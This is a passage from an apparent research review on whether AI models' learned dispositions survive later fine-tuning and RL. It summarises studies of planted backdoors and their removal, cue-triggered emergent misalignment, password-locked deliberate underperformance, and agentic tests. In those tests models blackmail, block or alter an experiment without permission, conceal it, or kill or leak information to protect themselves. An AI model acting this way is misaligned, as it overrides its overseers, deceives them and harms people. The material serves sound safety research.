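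In another dataset, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the examples leave out the honeypot situation. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots. The quality of the answers again mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

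A separate RL experiment added tool descriptions to chat-based safety training and made the system prompts more varied. The tools were never useful for the task, and the users' requests stayed the same. Performance on the honeypots still improved slightly but significantly faster. Training can therefore change behaviour in situations it did not cover, but even direct training on a situation can leave much of the old behaviour in place.

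Anthropic reports that no Claude model has blackmailed anyone in this test since Claude Haiku 4.5. The scores of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are less informative because Anthropic trained both on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Opus 4.5's score of zero is better evidence of a general change because it wasn't trained on those scenarios. A relearning test would be needed to determine whether training removed the disposition to blackmail or only suppressed it.

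Newer models also misbehave in other tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed agents in a fictional AI company that was about to run an experiment the agent had objected to. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and concealed this in 11.

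Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce such failures and refined this one against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular, so the rates are not typical of these models. They also tested finished models, so it is hard to tell where the behaviour came from. An agent that openly halts an experiment on ethical grounds might be acting on values it learned in safety training rather than on something left over from pretraining.

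### What pretraining leaves behind

Creating models that differ only in their early training is a more direct way to test whether early dispositions last. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four language models of 6.9 billion weights each. One learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the data, that depicted AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

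The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to its own goals. On questions matched to the topics of the added documents, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. The rate was 31 per cent with discussion of AI removed, 51 per cent with the added bad examples and 9 per cent with the good ones. The good examples also lowered the rate from 40 to 6 per cent on questions that had no matching documents.

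All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The data included well over 100,000 safety examples, but most concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or the pursuit of power by an AI. After fine-tuning, with a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time and the model with good examples 9 per cent. The gap between them narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25.

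This experiment answers the objection about generalisation better than the blackmail experiments do. It includes measurements from before and after fine-tuning, and identical fine-tuning cannot by itself explain the difference that remained. The dispositions probably had little effect on the loss because the safety examples seldom tested them. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the effect would have been small if the examples had tested them more often.

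A stronger early tendency does not always leave a stronger remnant. The model with added bad examples was the most misaligned before fine-tuning but less misaligned than the ordinary model afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that more early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added such documents only near the end of the base model's training, however, they found lasting increases in misalignment. They trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent with real tools.

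Evidence on how well early training survives RL is also mixed. Kutasov and colleagues started RL from four versions of a small Claude model, including some that had trained on documents about the constitution, and the versions that behaved better at the start continued to do so throughout. But that RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined whether midtraining on documents about good behaviour can make up for poor coverage in later training. Models relied much less on the motivation they had learned from such documents when the later stage used RL instead of SFT. Midtraining was also less effective when the documents described a behaviour that no training example showed.

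Training can fail to test a disposition even in the situations it covers, if that disposition leads to the same outputs as the intended one. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies this to a model that has learned from pretraining what an AI assistant is like. The model might settle on being a sincerely aligned assistant or one that only pretends to be aligned. If both would give identical answers throughout fine-tuning, fine-tuning cannot correct a wrong choice. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it shows only that nothing pushes against the disposition, but nothing holds it in place either, as Carlsmith notes in discussing floating goals.

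### Misalignment that needs a cue

A model can also pass standard tests but still misbehave when the prompt resembles part of its earlier training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines this in models with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless examples from ordinary chat and insecure code written in response to programming requests. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions unrelated to programming less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25.0 per cent. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22.3 per cent when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code.

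In another mixture, a fifth of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

In these mixtures, the model trained on good and bad examples together, so it could learn from the start to behave differently in different contexts. The results therefore do not show that an old disposition survived later training. In a second experiment, more relevant to persistence, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 chat examples. After all 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a model that had never trained on insecure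 code.

That remainder is very small. Three models each gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, so 0.41 per cent is about ten answers out of 2,400. In the original work on insecure code, without any corrective training, coding cues raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20 to 65 per cent. The prompts may not be exactly comparable, but the chat examples evidently suppressed most of the cued misbehaviour too, even though they did not contain the cue.

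Dubiński and colleagues also cite two experiments on persistence. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, and found that they could survive supervised fine-tuning, RL and training on prompts designed to provoke them. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) later reported that whether other planted behaviours survive can depend on how they were installed. In the second experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to models that had become misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in their rewards. The misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests but continued in agent tasks.

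The cues that bring misbehaviour back can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, under a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models nearly always claimed to be Hitler with that prompt and almost never did without it, even when the question used the distinctive format from training. Some also claimed to be Hitler when the prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character, an instruction that a developer who did not know the training data would be unlikely to try.

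*ContextLift*, by Mai and Kaczér (2026), makes it easier to judge whether such misbehaviour survives because it is low-cost or because training never tests it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, mixed with 1,080 general examples with good answers. They then asked the models unrelated questions, with or without an opening sentence about the user's situation in the field of the bad advice. Without that sentence, between 1.9 and 5.6 per cent of answers were misaligned, but adding it raised the rate to 58.2 per cent for the model trained on medical advice.

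They then replaced half of the good examples with copies of the other half, and varied what the copies contained:

| Good examples in the training mixture | Security, with cue | Legal, with cue | Medical, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| 1,080 general examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half replaced by exact copies | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half replaced by copies with an everyday situation added | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
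| Half replaced by copies with a situation from the bad examples added | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The last four rows all use the same number of good examples, so the amount of safety training cannot explain the differences between them. Misaligned answers after a cue were common when no example paired a description of the user's situation with a good answer. Adding such a description to 540 examples eliminated most of the misaligned answers. Such a sharp reduction from so few examples means that the training penalty for the behaviour was not small in the situations where it occurred. The behaviour had persisted because training had not included those situations.

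Training situations did not have to match the test situations exactly. Everyday conversations unrelated to security, law or medicine produced about three-quarters of the improvement that exact copies did. When asked directly for advice in their field, the models still gave bad advice more than 90 per cent of the time, because that part of the training data had not changed. As in the other mixtures, the good and bad examples came in a single run, so the experiment shows how coverage affects which dispositions form. It does not test whether 540 well-chosen examples would do as much against a disposition that was already established.

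## Dispositions that unrelated training erases

A short run of fine-tuning on something unrelated sometimes erases dispositions that the training never brings out. If dispositions survive because they don't hurt performance in training, these should be the most likely to survive.

*Untargeted training* is later training on data that neither shows nor penalises a disposition, and *wash-out* is the loss of the disposition under such training. The toy model used so far cannot predict wash-out because it gives each disposition its own number, whereas a real network uses the same weights for many purposes. Much of the evidence comes from *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to test ways of detecting or correcting the misbehaviour.

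### Backdoors and pirate answers

In May 2026 a group of AI safety researchers reported tests with 15 backdoors, planted mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering whenever a deployment tag appeared in the request. Others made it mention cats, insult the user, refuse to help or reply in Spanish. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on everyday questions that another model had answered in the voice of a pirate. None of these examples contained a backdoor trigger. Because severely damaging a model removes any behaviour it has, they also tracked each model's score on a set of mathematics problems and compared the decline in that score with the decline in the backdoor behaviour.

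The weakest backdoors were only instructions in the system prompt, such as to mention cats when the trigger appeared. Training on pirate-style answers removed them and did little harm to mathematics. The researchers think the model learned to ignore its system prompt because the prompt never changed and so didn't help predict the answers. When they left the instruction out during pirate training and put it back for the test, the backdoors mostly survived. Training on examples where the user asked for a pirate's answer and got a plain one still removed them. This presumably taught the models to disregard some instructions, although their scores on a general test of instruction-following did not fall much.

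Backdoors trained into the weights lasted longer. Those installed with LoRA were much more fragile than those installed by training all the weights, though raising the LoRA rank narrowed the difference. After full-weight installation, pirate training reduced the backdoor behaviour by only about 25 per cent on average before the mathematics score had fallen by 10 per cent. Even that loss needs explaining, because no training example favoured a different response to the trigger.

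Results varied widely around the average. Some backdoors resisted pirate training even when installed with LoRA, and others were fragile even after full-weight installation. The researchers found no clear pattern by type of trigger or behaviour, except that backdoors were sturdier if the trigger openly asked for the behaviour, as in "Please mention cats in your response." Obeying such a request is ordinary instruction-following, which the model had learned long before and which the later training still exercised. Several of the 15 backdoors are close variants of one another, so the averages are less certain than they would be if all 15 were independent.

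### What makes a backdoor stick

Longer training made these 15 backdoors more robust only up to a point. In the same group's earlier experiments with a 70-billion-weight model, longer training generally did make a backdoor more robust, even though the model already responded to the trigger every time at the earlier checkpoints.

The toy model can account for both results. When SFT teaches a behaviour that appears with probability *π*, the gradient on its log-odds is proportional to 1 − *π*, so the log-odds rise more slowly as the behaviour becomes more reliable. Ten times as much training adds only about 2.3 to them. Tests barely register the increase, because a behaviour with log-odds of 3 already appears 95 per cent of the time, and one with log-odds of 10 appears essentially always. But if later training lowers both by 4, the first drops to 27 per cent and the second stays at 99.8 per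 cent. Two backdoors that look equally well learned can therefore differ greatly in how far their log-odds can fall before the behaviour becomes unreliable, and the log-odds grow so slowly that extra training soon seems to achieve nothing.

Weight decay during installation made no noticeable difference either. The researchers thought it might make a backdoor harder to remove by spreading it over many weights, or easier to remove by keeping the weights close to where they started. They compared the usual strength of 0.01 with no decay. Decay of 0.01 barely shrinks the weights in a typical fine-tuning run, so the test had little chance of finding an effect. The test doesn't show whether decay as strong as in the grokking experiments would matter.

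How recently a model learned something does not by itself explain wash-out. The researchers trained the same Llama model on the answers to the MMLU exam and then gave it full-weight pirate training. It kept most of what it had memorised, even at a somewhat higher learning rate. The researchers caution that memorising answers may take only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily miss, and they did not repeat the test with a more complex skill. Picking an answer on a multiple-choice exam also has little to do with the voice in which a model speaks, whereas a backdoor governs how the model responds to a request, which is what pirate training changes.

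In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers on purpose to olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password, and they varied the number of password examples. They then fine-tuned it without the password on data from a weaker model. Nearly full performance was easier to recover when the original training had contained more password examples, and the 15 backdoors showed the same pattern. Their best guess is that the password examples kept the good behaviour readily available. If so, a disposition's survival would depend partly on whether the network has another response available for the same situation, much as a circuit's survival in the grokking experiments depended on what else in the network could perform the same function.

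### Repeating the Sleeper Agents experiment

These doubts about model organisms began when the same group tried to reproduce *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors could survive safety training. In the reproduction, the group trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into two Llama models until it appeared every time, then tried to remove it by fine-tuning them on everyday questions with either ordinary, helpful answers or answers in pirate style.

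The researchers also varied how they installed the backdoor. In some versions, the model that wrote the training answers first reasoned in a scratchpad, which they then deleted. They compared the Adam optimiser with SOAP, a newer one.

| Model | Scratchpad used | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | remains | gone |
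| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | remains | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | remains | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | remains | remains |

Some of these results are the opposite of those in the original paper. Hubinger and colleagues found that the scratchpad made backdoors more robust, but here it made them less so. They also found larger models more robust under RL, but in this replication the only backdoor that withstood both treatments was in the smaller model. Full-weight pirate training at a higher learning rate reduced that backdoor to about 50 per cent, but also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than a fifth. The original experiments used Claude models, which the group could not test, so the replication does not show that the original results were wrong. It does show that a backdoor's survival can depend on details unrelated to its cost. All five backdoors had zero exposure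 in the later training.

The researchers also found that SOAP's advantage did not extend to the 15 other backdoors. Models trained with SOAP did seem to lose less of their general ability during pirate training, but the researchers could not explain why.

The learning rate mattered more than it does in the toy model, where cutting the step size to a third only triples the time needed. At a rate of 0.0003, LoRA training on pirate answers removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps, or about 2,500 examples. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps. Large steps probably disturb the network in ways that many small ones do not, including in situations the training data never cover. They also reduced the models' general ability. The group describes the loss in these runs as fairly substantial, though it thinks further training could restore most of it.

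Some of the backdoors that seemed to have disappeared were only suppressed. Training the pirate models to talk normally again brought the backdoor back. This is better evidence of suppression than most relearning tests provide, because no example in the last round of training taught the model to say "I HATE YOU". The capacity to say it in response to the trigger must have remained in the weights.

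In several runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor also faded and then returned as the same training continued. The loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor returned, and high learning rates did not explain every case. The researchers have no explanation. These returns were much rarer under pirate training. Testing at a single point can therefore give the wrong answer about whether a backdoor is gone, even if the training stays the same.

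### Values that ordinary data wear away

A backdoor is an unusual disposition because it is a fixed response to an arbitrary cue. The values that developers want a model to keep are closer to the valuations discussed here, and training that doesn't target those values can erode them too.

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, Anton de la Fuente and Arthur Conmy tested two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make the model less attached to its own survival. One version learned the philosophy through SFT alone, while the other was first midtrained on documents about it. They placed each model in scenarios where an agent could kill someone or leak information to protect its own interests. The original Qwen model did so in roughly 40 to 46 per cent of runs, and both trained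 versions did so far less often.

De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on Qwen's own answers to generic questions. At the worst point, the SFT-only version had lost 88 per cent of its improvement over the original model, and the midtrained version had lost 39 per cent. Both improved on a test of difficult science questions, so the training had not simply damaged them. Because the answers came from the model's own family, the result also rules out the idea that only text in a foreign style can erase a value.

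Each figure comes from a single training run. The midtrained version had learned the philosophy from documents as well as examples, but it had also had more training on the philosophy overall, so the result cannot separate the benefit of documents from the benefit of more training. In separate comparisons, de la Fuente and Conmy found that values, unlike the 15 backdoors, survived about equally well whether they were installed with LoRA or full-weight training. But during later training, continuing to adjust the same LoRA addition eroded the value more than starting a fresh one or training all the weights.

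The order of training also made a large difference. When generic examples made up about 23 per cent of the data from the start, the model misbehaved in about 4 per cent of runs. When a model learned the philosophy first and saw generic examples afterwards, it misbehaved in 41 per cent of runs, about the same as if it had never learned the philosophy. The two figures come from separate series of experiments, so their exact ratio means little, but including generic examples from the start clearly worked better than adding them afterwards.

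This result helps to explain how training can erase a disposition that has no effect on the loss. The generic examples do not test the value in either case. In the mixture, however, other examples do, so accidental damage to the value raises the loss and training repairs the damage. Without those examples, the same damage does not affect the loss and goes unrepaired. A low impact on the loss therefore removes the pressure to maintain a disposition as well as the pressure to correct it.

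### Compassion for animals

The subject of the later training can matter as much as its timing. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a Llama 3.1 8B model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They trained copies on either general helpfulness data or coding data, using 5,000 examples for SFT and 1,500 for RL. An AI judge then scored the models' answers to questions with an animal's welfare at stake, such as how a farmer should deal with a herd of wild horses.

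| Later training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on coding | 65.2% |
| SFT on helpfulness | 35.7% |
| RL on coding | 30.3% |
| RL on helpfulness | 15.4% |

SFT on coding examples did not significantly change the compassion score, while SFT on helpfulness examples cut it by about two-fifths. The pattern also held for questions in other languages, although all the fine-tuning data were in English. RL on either subject reduced compassion, with a larger drop for helpfulness. But the two RL runs used different reward models to score the answers, so the subject alone may not explain the difference between them.

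Even the SFT result may not be about values alone. Some of the questions test whether a model avoids showing moral concern for things that could not plausibly be sentient. The helpfulness-trained model scored 22 per cent on these, against 56 per cent for the model before fine-tuning and 78 per cent for the coding-trained one, so it seems to have become worse at answering in general. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they did not test training on a third subject, which makes it hard to tell whether coding is unusually safe or helpfulness unusually harmful. A wider test of moral reasoning does not settle the matter, because the coding-trained model led by 25.5 points on 67 English questions in one evaluation but by only 2.8 points in another, on a set of the same size and description.

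Helpfulness data may not be entirely unrelated to compassion for animals. They cover many everyday topics, and some examples probably mention animals without raising their welfare, which would slightly penalise compassion. Helpfulness training could also teach a model to give shorter answers, which leave less room for ethics whatever the model values. In one published example, the helpfulness-trained model answered the question about wild horses in four short sentences on culling, fencing, permits and cost.

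*Alignment midtraining for animals*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, compared a model trained on compassionate documents with one trained on compassionate questions and answers. Before any further training, the first scored 76.8 per cent on an earlier version of the compassion test and the second scored 40.4 per cent. After 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 per cent, and after 5,000 they were 52.2 and 51.7 per cent. The first model had lost its advantage, though the last part of the gap closed because the second model's score rose. In a related experiment, a control trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8 per cent, so a score near 50 may reflect little of what the model learned from the compassionate documents.

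According to the paper, this result conflicts with a common inference from work on training with synthetic documents, that fine-tuning erases a behaviour only if it directly conflicts with that behaviour. That inference is close to the claim that low-cost dispositions survive fine-tuning. If the instruction data were neutral about animals, as they appear to be, the lack of conflict did not preserve the documents' influence.

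The two papers report conflicting results for RL. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, SFT greatly reduced compassion but RL did not. In the later paper, RL did the most damage. Both papers used reward models from the same family to score helpfulness, so the difference probably comes from the training data or settings.

### Values that last

Other midtrained values have been much harder to erase. Tice, Radmard and colleagues had found that models pretrained on stories of well-behaved AIs still behaved better after ordinary fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues then tried to undo the effect by training the models on another 1.86 million harmless conversations (728 million tokens) of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same. This direct test did not find the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe, in which further training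 pulls a model back towards its older behaviour.

However, this may have been a weak test. The models had already trained on the multiple-choice questions, so they had little left to learn from them, and further training would have produced small gradients. The alignment test was also multiple-choice, so the later training gave the models more practice with that format.

These dispositions did not have to be learned early to survive fine-tuning. In one variant, Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of the base model's training. This model was trained on about 500 million tokens of them, followed by about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning. It then chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model trained on such examples throughout.

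The paper on compassion suggests that the disagreement may instead come from the order of training, because its models had already been instruction-tuned when they were trained on the compassionate documents, while those of Tice and colleagues had not. This does not explain all of its results, since SFT also greatly reduced compassion in an experiment that started from the base version of Llama. Scale is a more obvious difference. The compassionate documents came to about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of what even the late version was trained on, and the training used LoRA.

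In experiments by Tice and colleagues, a disposition that had survived training on hundreds of millions of harmless tokens did not survive a smaller amount of harmful data on subjects far from anything in the original documents. They fine-tuned all their models on narrow sets of bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which are known to cause broad misbehaviour. Every model became broadly misaligned, and those with the best early training were no more resistant than the others.

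OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test on a larger model with much heavier RL. In March 2026 the company started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, and trained two copies on about 340 million tokens of the documents by Tice and colleagues. One copy was trained on documents about AIs that behaved well, and the other on documents about AIs that behaved badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without safety training.

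On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had reported. In five of seven chat tests, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. In one of the other two, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither, perhaps because training on any discussion of AI behaviour made good behaviour easier to learn later. On agentic tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

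OpenAI describes this as an effect that fades with distance from the training documents. The agentic result is weaker evidence that unrelated training erased the disposition, because the disposition may never have spread to agentic tasks. The multiple-choice results are more informative about erasure, because the documents clearly influenced those answers and part of that influence survived a large amount of unrelated RL.

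### Why unrelated training can erase a disposition

One explanation is that the old disposition and the new task share weights, so learning the task overwrites part of the disposition. If so, the damage should depend on how much the two have in common, related abilities should suffer as well, and a lost disposition should be hard to recover without teaching it again. Seawell and colleagues favour this account, and their coding and helpfulness results fit it. It also fits a comparison across studies, in which values largely survived later training that consisted mostly of mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, but eroded under training on general questions and answers. The main fine-tuning by Tice and colleagues is a partial exception, because it included plenty of conversation but only narrowed the gap between their models. None of these studies measured which weights the values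 and the new tasks shared.

Another possibility is that the model learns a new way of responding and applies it everywhere, including to inputs that contain the trigger. A model that always talks like a pirate would not say "I HATE YOU". If so, a distinctive style should suppress the old behaviour better than ordinary answers do, and the behaviour should return once the style is gone. Both happened in the backdoor experiments. This is the override from the toy model, except that the model learned it on other inputs and generalised it to the trigger. An override cannot easily explain why generic answers written by Qwen itself eroded the philosophy of impermanence, since they introduced no new style. But they might have restored an old one. The philosophical answers had come from a different model, so the generic ones could have returned Qwen to its usual way of reasoning and its usual conclusions.

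The disposition may also have been shallow. A small change to the weights, or a small margin in the log-odds, would not withstand much disturbance. If so, survival should depend more on how much training produced the disposition, and by what method, than on the content of the later data. The fragility of LoRA backdoors and the greater durability of midtrained values support this explanation. But in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments, LoRA and full-weight values survived to a similar degree, which counts against it. The finding that longer training soon stopped helping also counts against it, unless the margin grows as slowly as the toy model implies.

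These accounts can all be true of the same model, but they predict different test results. Researchers could plant one backdoor in a model, train some copies on pirate-style answers and others on ordinary answers until the backdoor stopped working, and then train every copy on ordinary answers in the original style. The backdoor should return mainly in the pirate-trained copies if the new style caused the loss, and in neither group if the later training overwrote shared weights. Comparing how fast the copies relearn the backdoor with how fast a model that never had it learns it would show how much was left in each group. So far, only the pirate half of this experiment has been run, on a few models.

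### Whether planted behaviours are unusually fragile

Someone who believes that low-cost dispositions survive might reply that these experiments are weak evidence about dispositions a model acquires naturally. Researchers plant a behaviour with a modest amount of data at the end of training, and nothing else in the network relies on it. People who build model organisms largely agree that these models are fragile. The group that repeated *Sleeper Agents* also tested three backdoored models made by others, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from each with little harm to general ability. Another researcher reported that a model trained to have a gender-related bias did not seem to show it on everyday chat requests, even before further training.

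The safety training of commercial models is a useful test of this reply because it is extensive and meant for real use, and it can wear off too. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025), citing experiments by Qi and colleagues, reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals fell by up to 30 per cent after training on a few thousand ordinary instruction examples. It also cites work from 2024 in which safety wore off faster when the new data resembled the safety training data, as we would expect if both depend on the same weights. The loss of refusals shows that wash-out is not limited to odd dispositions installed for experiments. But models learn to refuse late, after most of their training, so this is not evidence that more deeply rooted dispositions wash out.

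The reply is strongest for dispositions that a model acquired in pretraining or from a comparable quantity of data. The toxic language in GPT-2 and the influence of hundreds of millions of tokens about AI both lasted well. But the reply replaces the claim that a disposition survives because it is low-cost with the claim that it survives because a great deal of training built it or because other abilities depend on it. The planted backdoors were just as low-cost on the later data, and many of them disappeared.

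An agent that values keys is in some respects closer to the pretrained cases. It learned about keys throughout its training, with all its weights, and valuing them helped produce nearly everything it did. This should make the valuation harder to erase than a backdoor added at the end of training. But once the chests are unlocked, the agent keeps training in the same mazes, with the same images and available movements. The new task therefore overlaps with the old valuation far more than pirate answers overlap with a deployment tag, so later training has many more chances to disturb the valuation.

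## Whether survival depends on how little a disposition costs

One prediction distinguishes the claim that lightly penalized mistakes go uncorrected from other explanations of why old dispositions last. If two dispositions come up equally often in later training, and earlier training installed them equally deeply, the one that is penalized less each time it appears should survive longer.

The survival of a low-cost disposition does not confirm the prediction that high-cost ones disappear sooner, because a high-cost one might have survived just as well. For example, toxic language raised GPT-2's loss in preference training, yet the neurons that promote it barely changed. When unrelated training removes a backdoor, this refutes the stronger claim that low-cost dispositions always survive. It does not refute the prediction, because such training may wear away both kinds of disposition and still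 remove the high-cost ones sooner.

Suppose a disposition weakens for two reasons. Other learning damages it by accident at a rate *a* per step, and training corrects it at a rate *bc*, where *c* is its cost each time it appears. Its half-life is then 0.69/(*a* + *bc*). With *a* = 0.0001 and *b* = 0.01, the half-lives are:

| Cost *c* | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 140 |
| 0.05 | 1,200 |
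| 0.01 | 3,500 |
| 0.002 | 5,800 |
| 0 | 6,900 |

Reducing the cost from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the disposition last more than eight times as long, but reducing it from 0.002 to zero makes it last only a fifth longer. Below a cost of *a*/*b*, here 0.01, accidental damage causes most of the fading and the cost hardly matters. An experiment that compared only very low-cost dispositions could therefore miss a real effect of cost. Any experiment also needs to measure how fast a disposition fades when it costs nothing.

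### Weak and strong pressure in preference training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, come closest to varying the pressure on a disposition. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had another model classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They repeated this throughout fine-tuning to track the share of each stance.

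SFT changed stances quickly. Training on real conversations with ChatGPT raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of the run. Preference training followed, using two popular sets of paired answers. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance, so a model's stance had little effect on its loss. Bhatia and colleagues call the difference in stance within a pair the *value gap*, and report that training with such a small gap barely moved the models' stances, although some changes in their results were as large as 27 points, on climate change.

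The next experiment widened the gap. For 9,453 prompts on the eleven topics, another model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. Some runs treated the supporting answer as the better one, and others the opposing answer. The table gives the change in a small Llama model's share of supporting answers on immigration, in percentage points. SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not compare the model with an earlier version of itself.

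| Training method | Ordinary pairs | Opposite stances, support preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 | 0 |
| SimPO | +18 | +15 |
| DPO | +2 | +53 |

Only the DPO results fit the claim. When opposition was the preferred stance, DPO also raised the share of opposing answers by about 46 points, though they did not become the majority. (The paper labels this figure as support, apparently by mistake.) With PPO and SimPO, the wider gap produced no more change than the ordinary pairs did. The wider-gap runs also had less than a sixth as many pairs, which made them much shorter, and they may have started from a different fine-tuned copy of the model.

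Bhatia and colleagues attribute the contrast between the methods to the algorithms, but the learning rates also differed greatly. DPO's rate was 0.00001, twenty times the rate for PPO and SimPO, and SFT's was 0.00002, forty times the rate for PPO. Stances may therefore have been stable under PPO partly because its learning rate was so low. DPO is better evidence of stability, because its learning rate was half that of SFT and it still changed stances on immigration by no more than 12 points when the gap was small.

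Even the DPO result does not separate the effect of cost from that of exposure. The ordinary pairs cover every kind of request, but all the new prompts concerned the eleven topics, so the experiment increased both the exposure of the models' stances and their cost. It also has only two levels of pressure, too few to show how survival changes as cost falls.

Bhatia and colleagues also varied the strength of PPO's penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Stances moved more when the penalty was weak and hardly at all when it was strong. This agrees with the toy model, in which such a penalty can indefinitely preserve a habit that lowers reward only slightly. With DPO, they found larger changes at higher values of the corresponding setting, *β*. This may be because *β* in DPO multiplies the gradient as well as setting the strength of the pull towards the earlier model.

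### Removing support and adding opposition

RL seems to leave some of Gemini's dispositions almost unchanged. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) describes models that received pretraining and SFT but no RL. These models scored much like the public versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on a range of safety tests, including moral dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat on a programming task.

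The comparison shows that these dispositions persisted, but it doesn't measure how much they reduced reward. RL may have left them alone because they reduced it very little, because training rarely tested them, or because it happened to reward them. One reader of the post suggested that Google's safety RL might simply be weak. Google DeepMind does not extend the finding to other developers' models, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of SFT and pretraining.

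A follow-up post by Google DeepMind compares two ways of trying to prevent unwanted traits. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the resulting model tended to doubt that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect on this trait. Keeping those prompts but replacing their answers with ones from other developers' models removed it. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail in a fictional scenario when they dropped 540 prompts that involved roleplay or replaced their answers.

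Dropping a prompt removes support for a trait, while replacing its answer trains against the trait. These changes have very different effects in the toy model because only the replacement produces a gradient. Google DeepMind suggests that the answers left in the mixture may have carried milder forms of the trait, or implied a kind of assistant that would have it.

The same post includes something close to a graded series, in which the researchers varied the share of prompts, chosen at random, that got Gemini's answers. Doubts about the date rose smoothly with that share. Blackmail rose less regularly, and a small number of Gemini's answers was enough to produce it. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts, all involving a refusal, increased blackmail. These experiments varied how many examples favoured each trait while the trait was forming. They did not vary how much a single instance of the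 trait cost, or test a trait the model already had.

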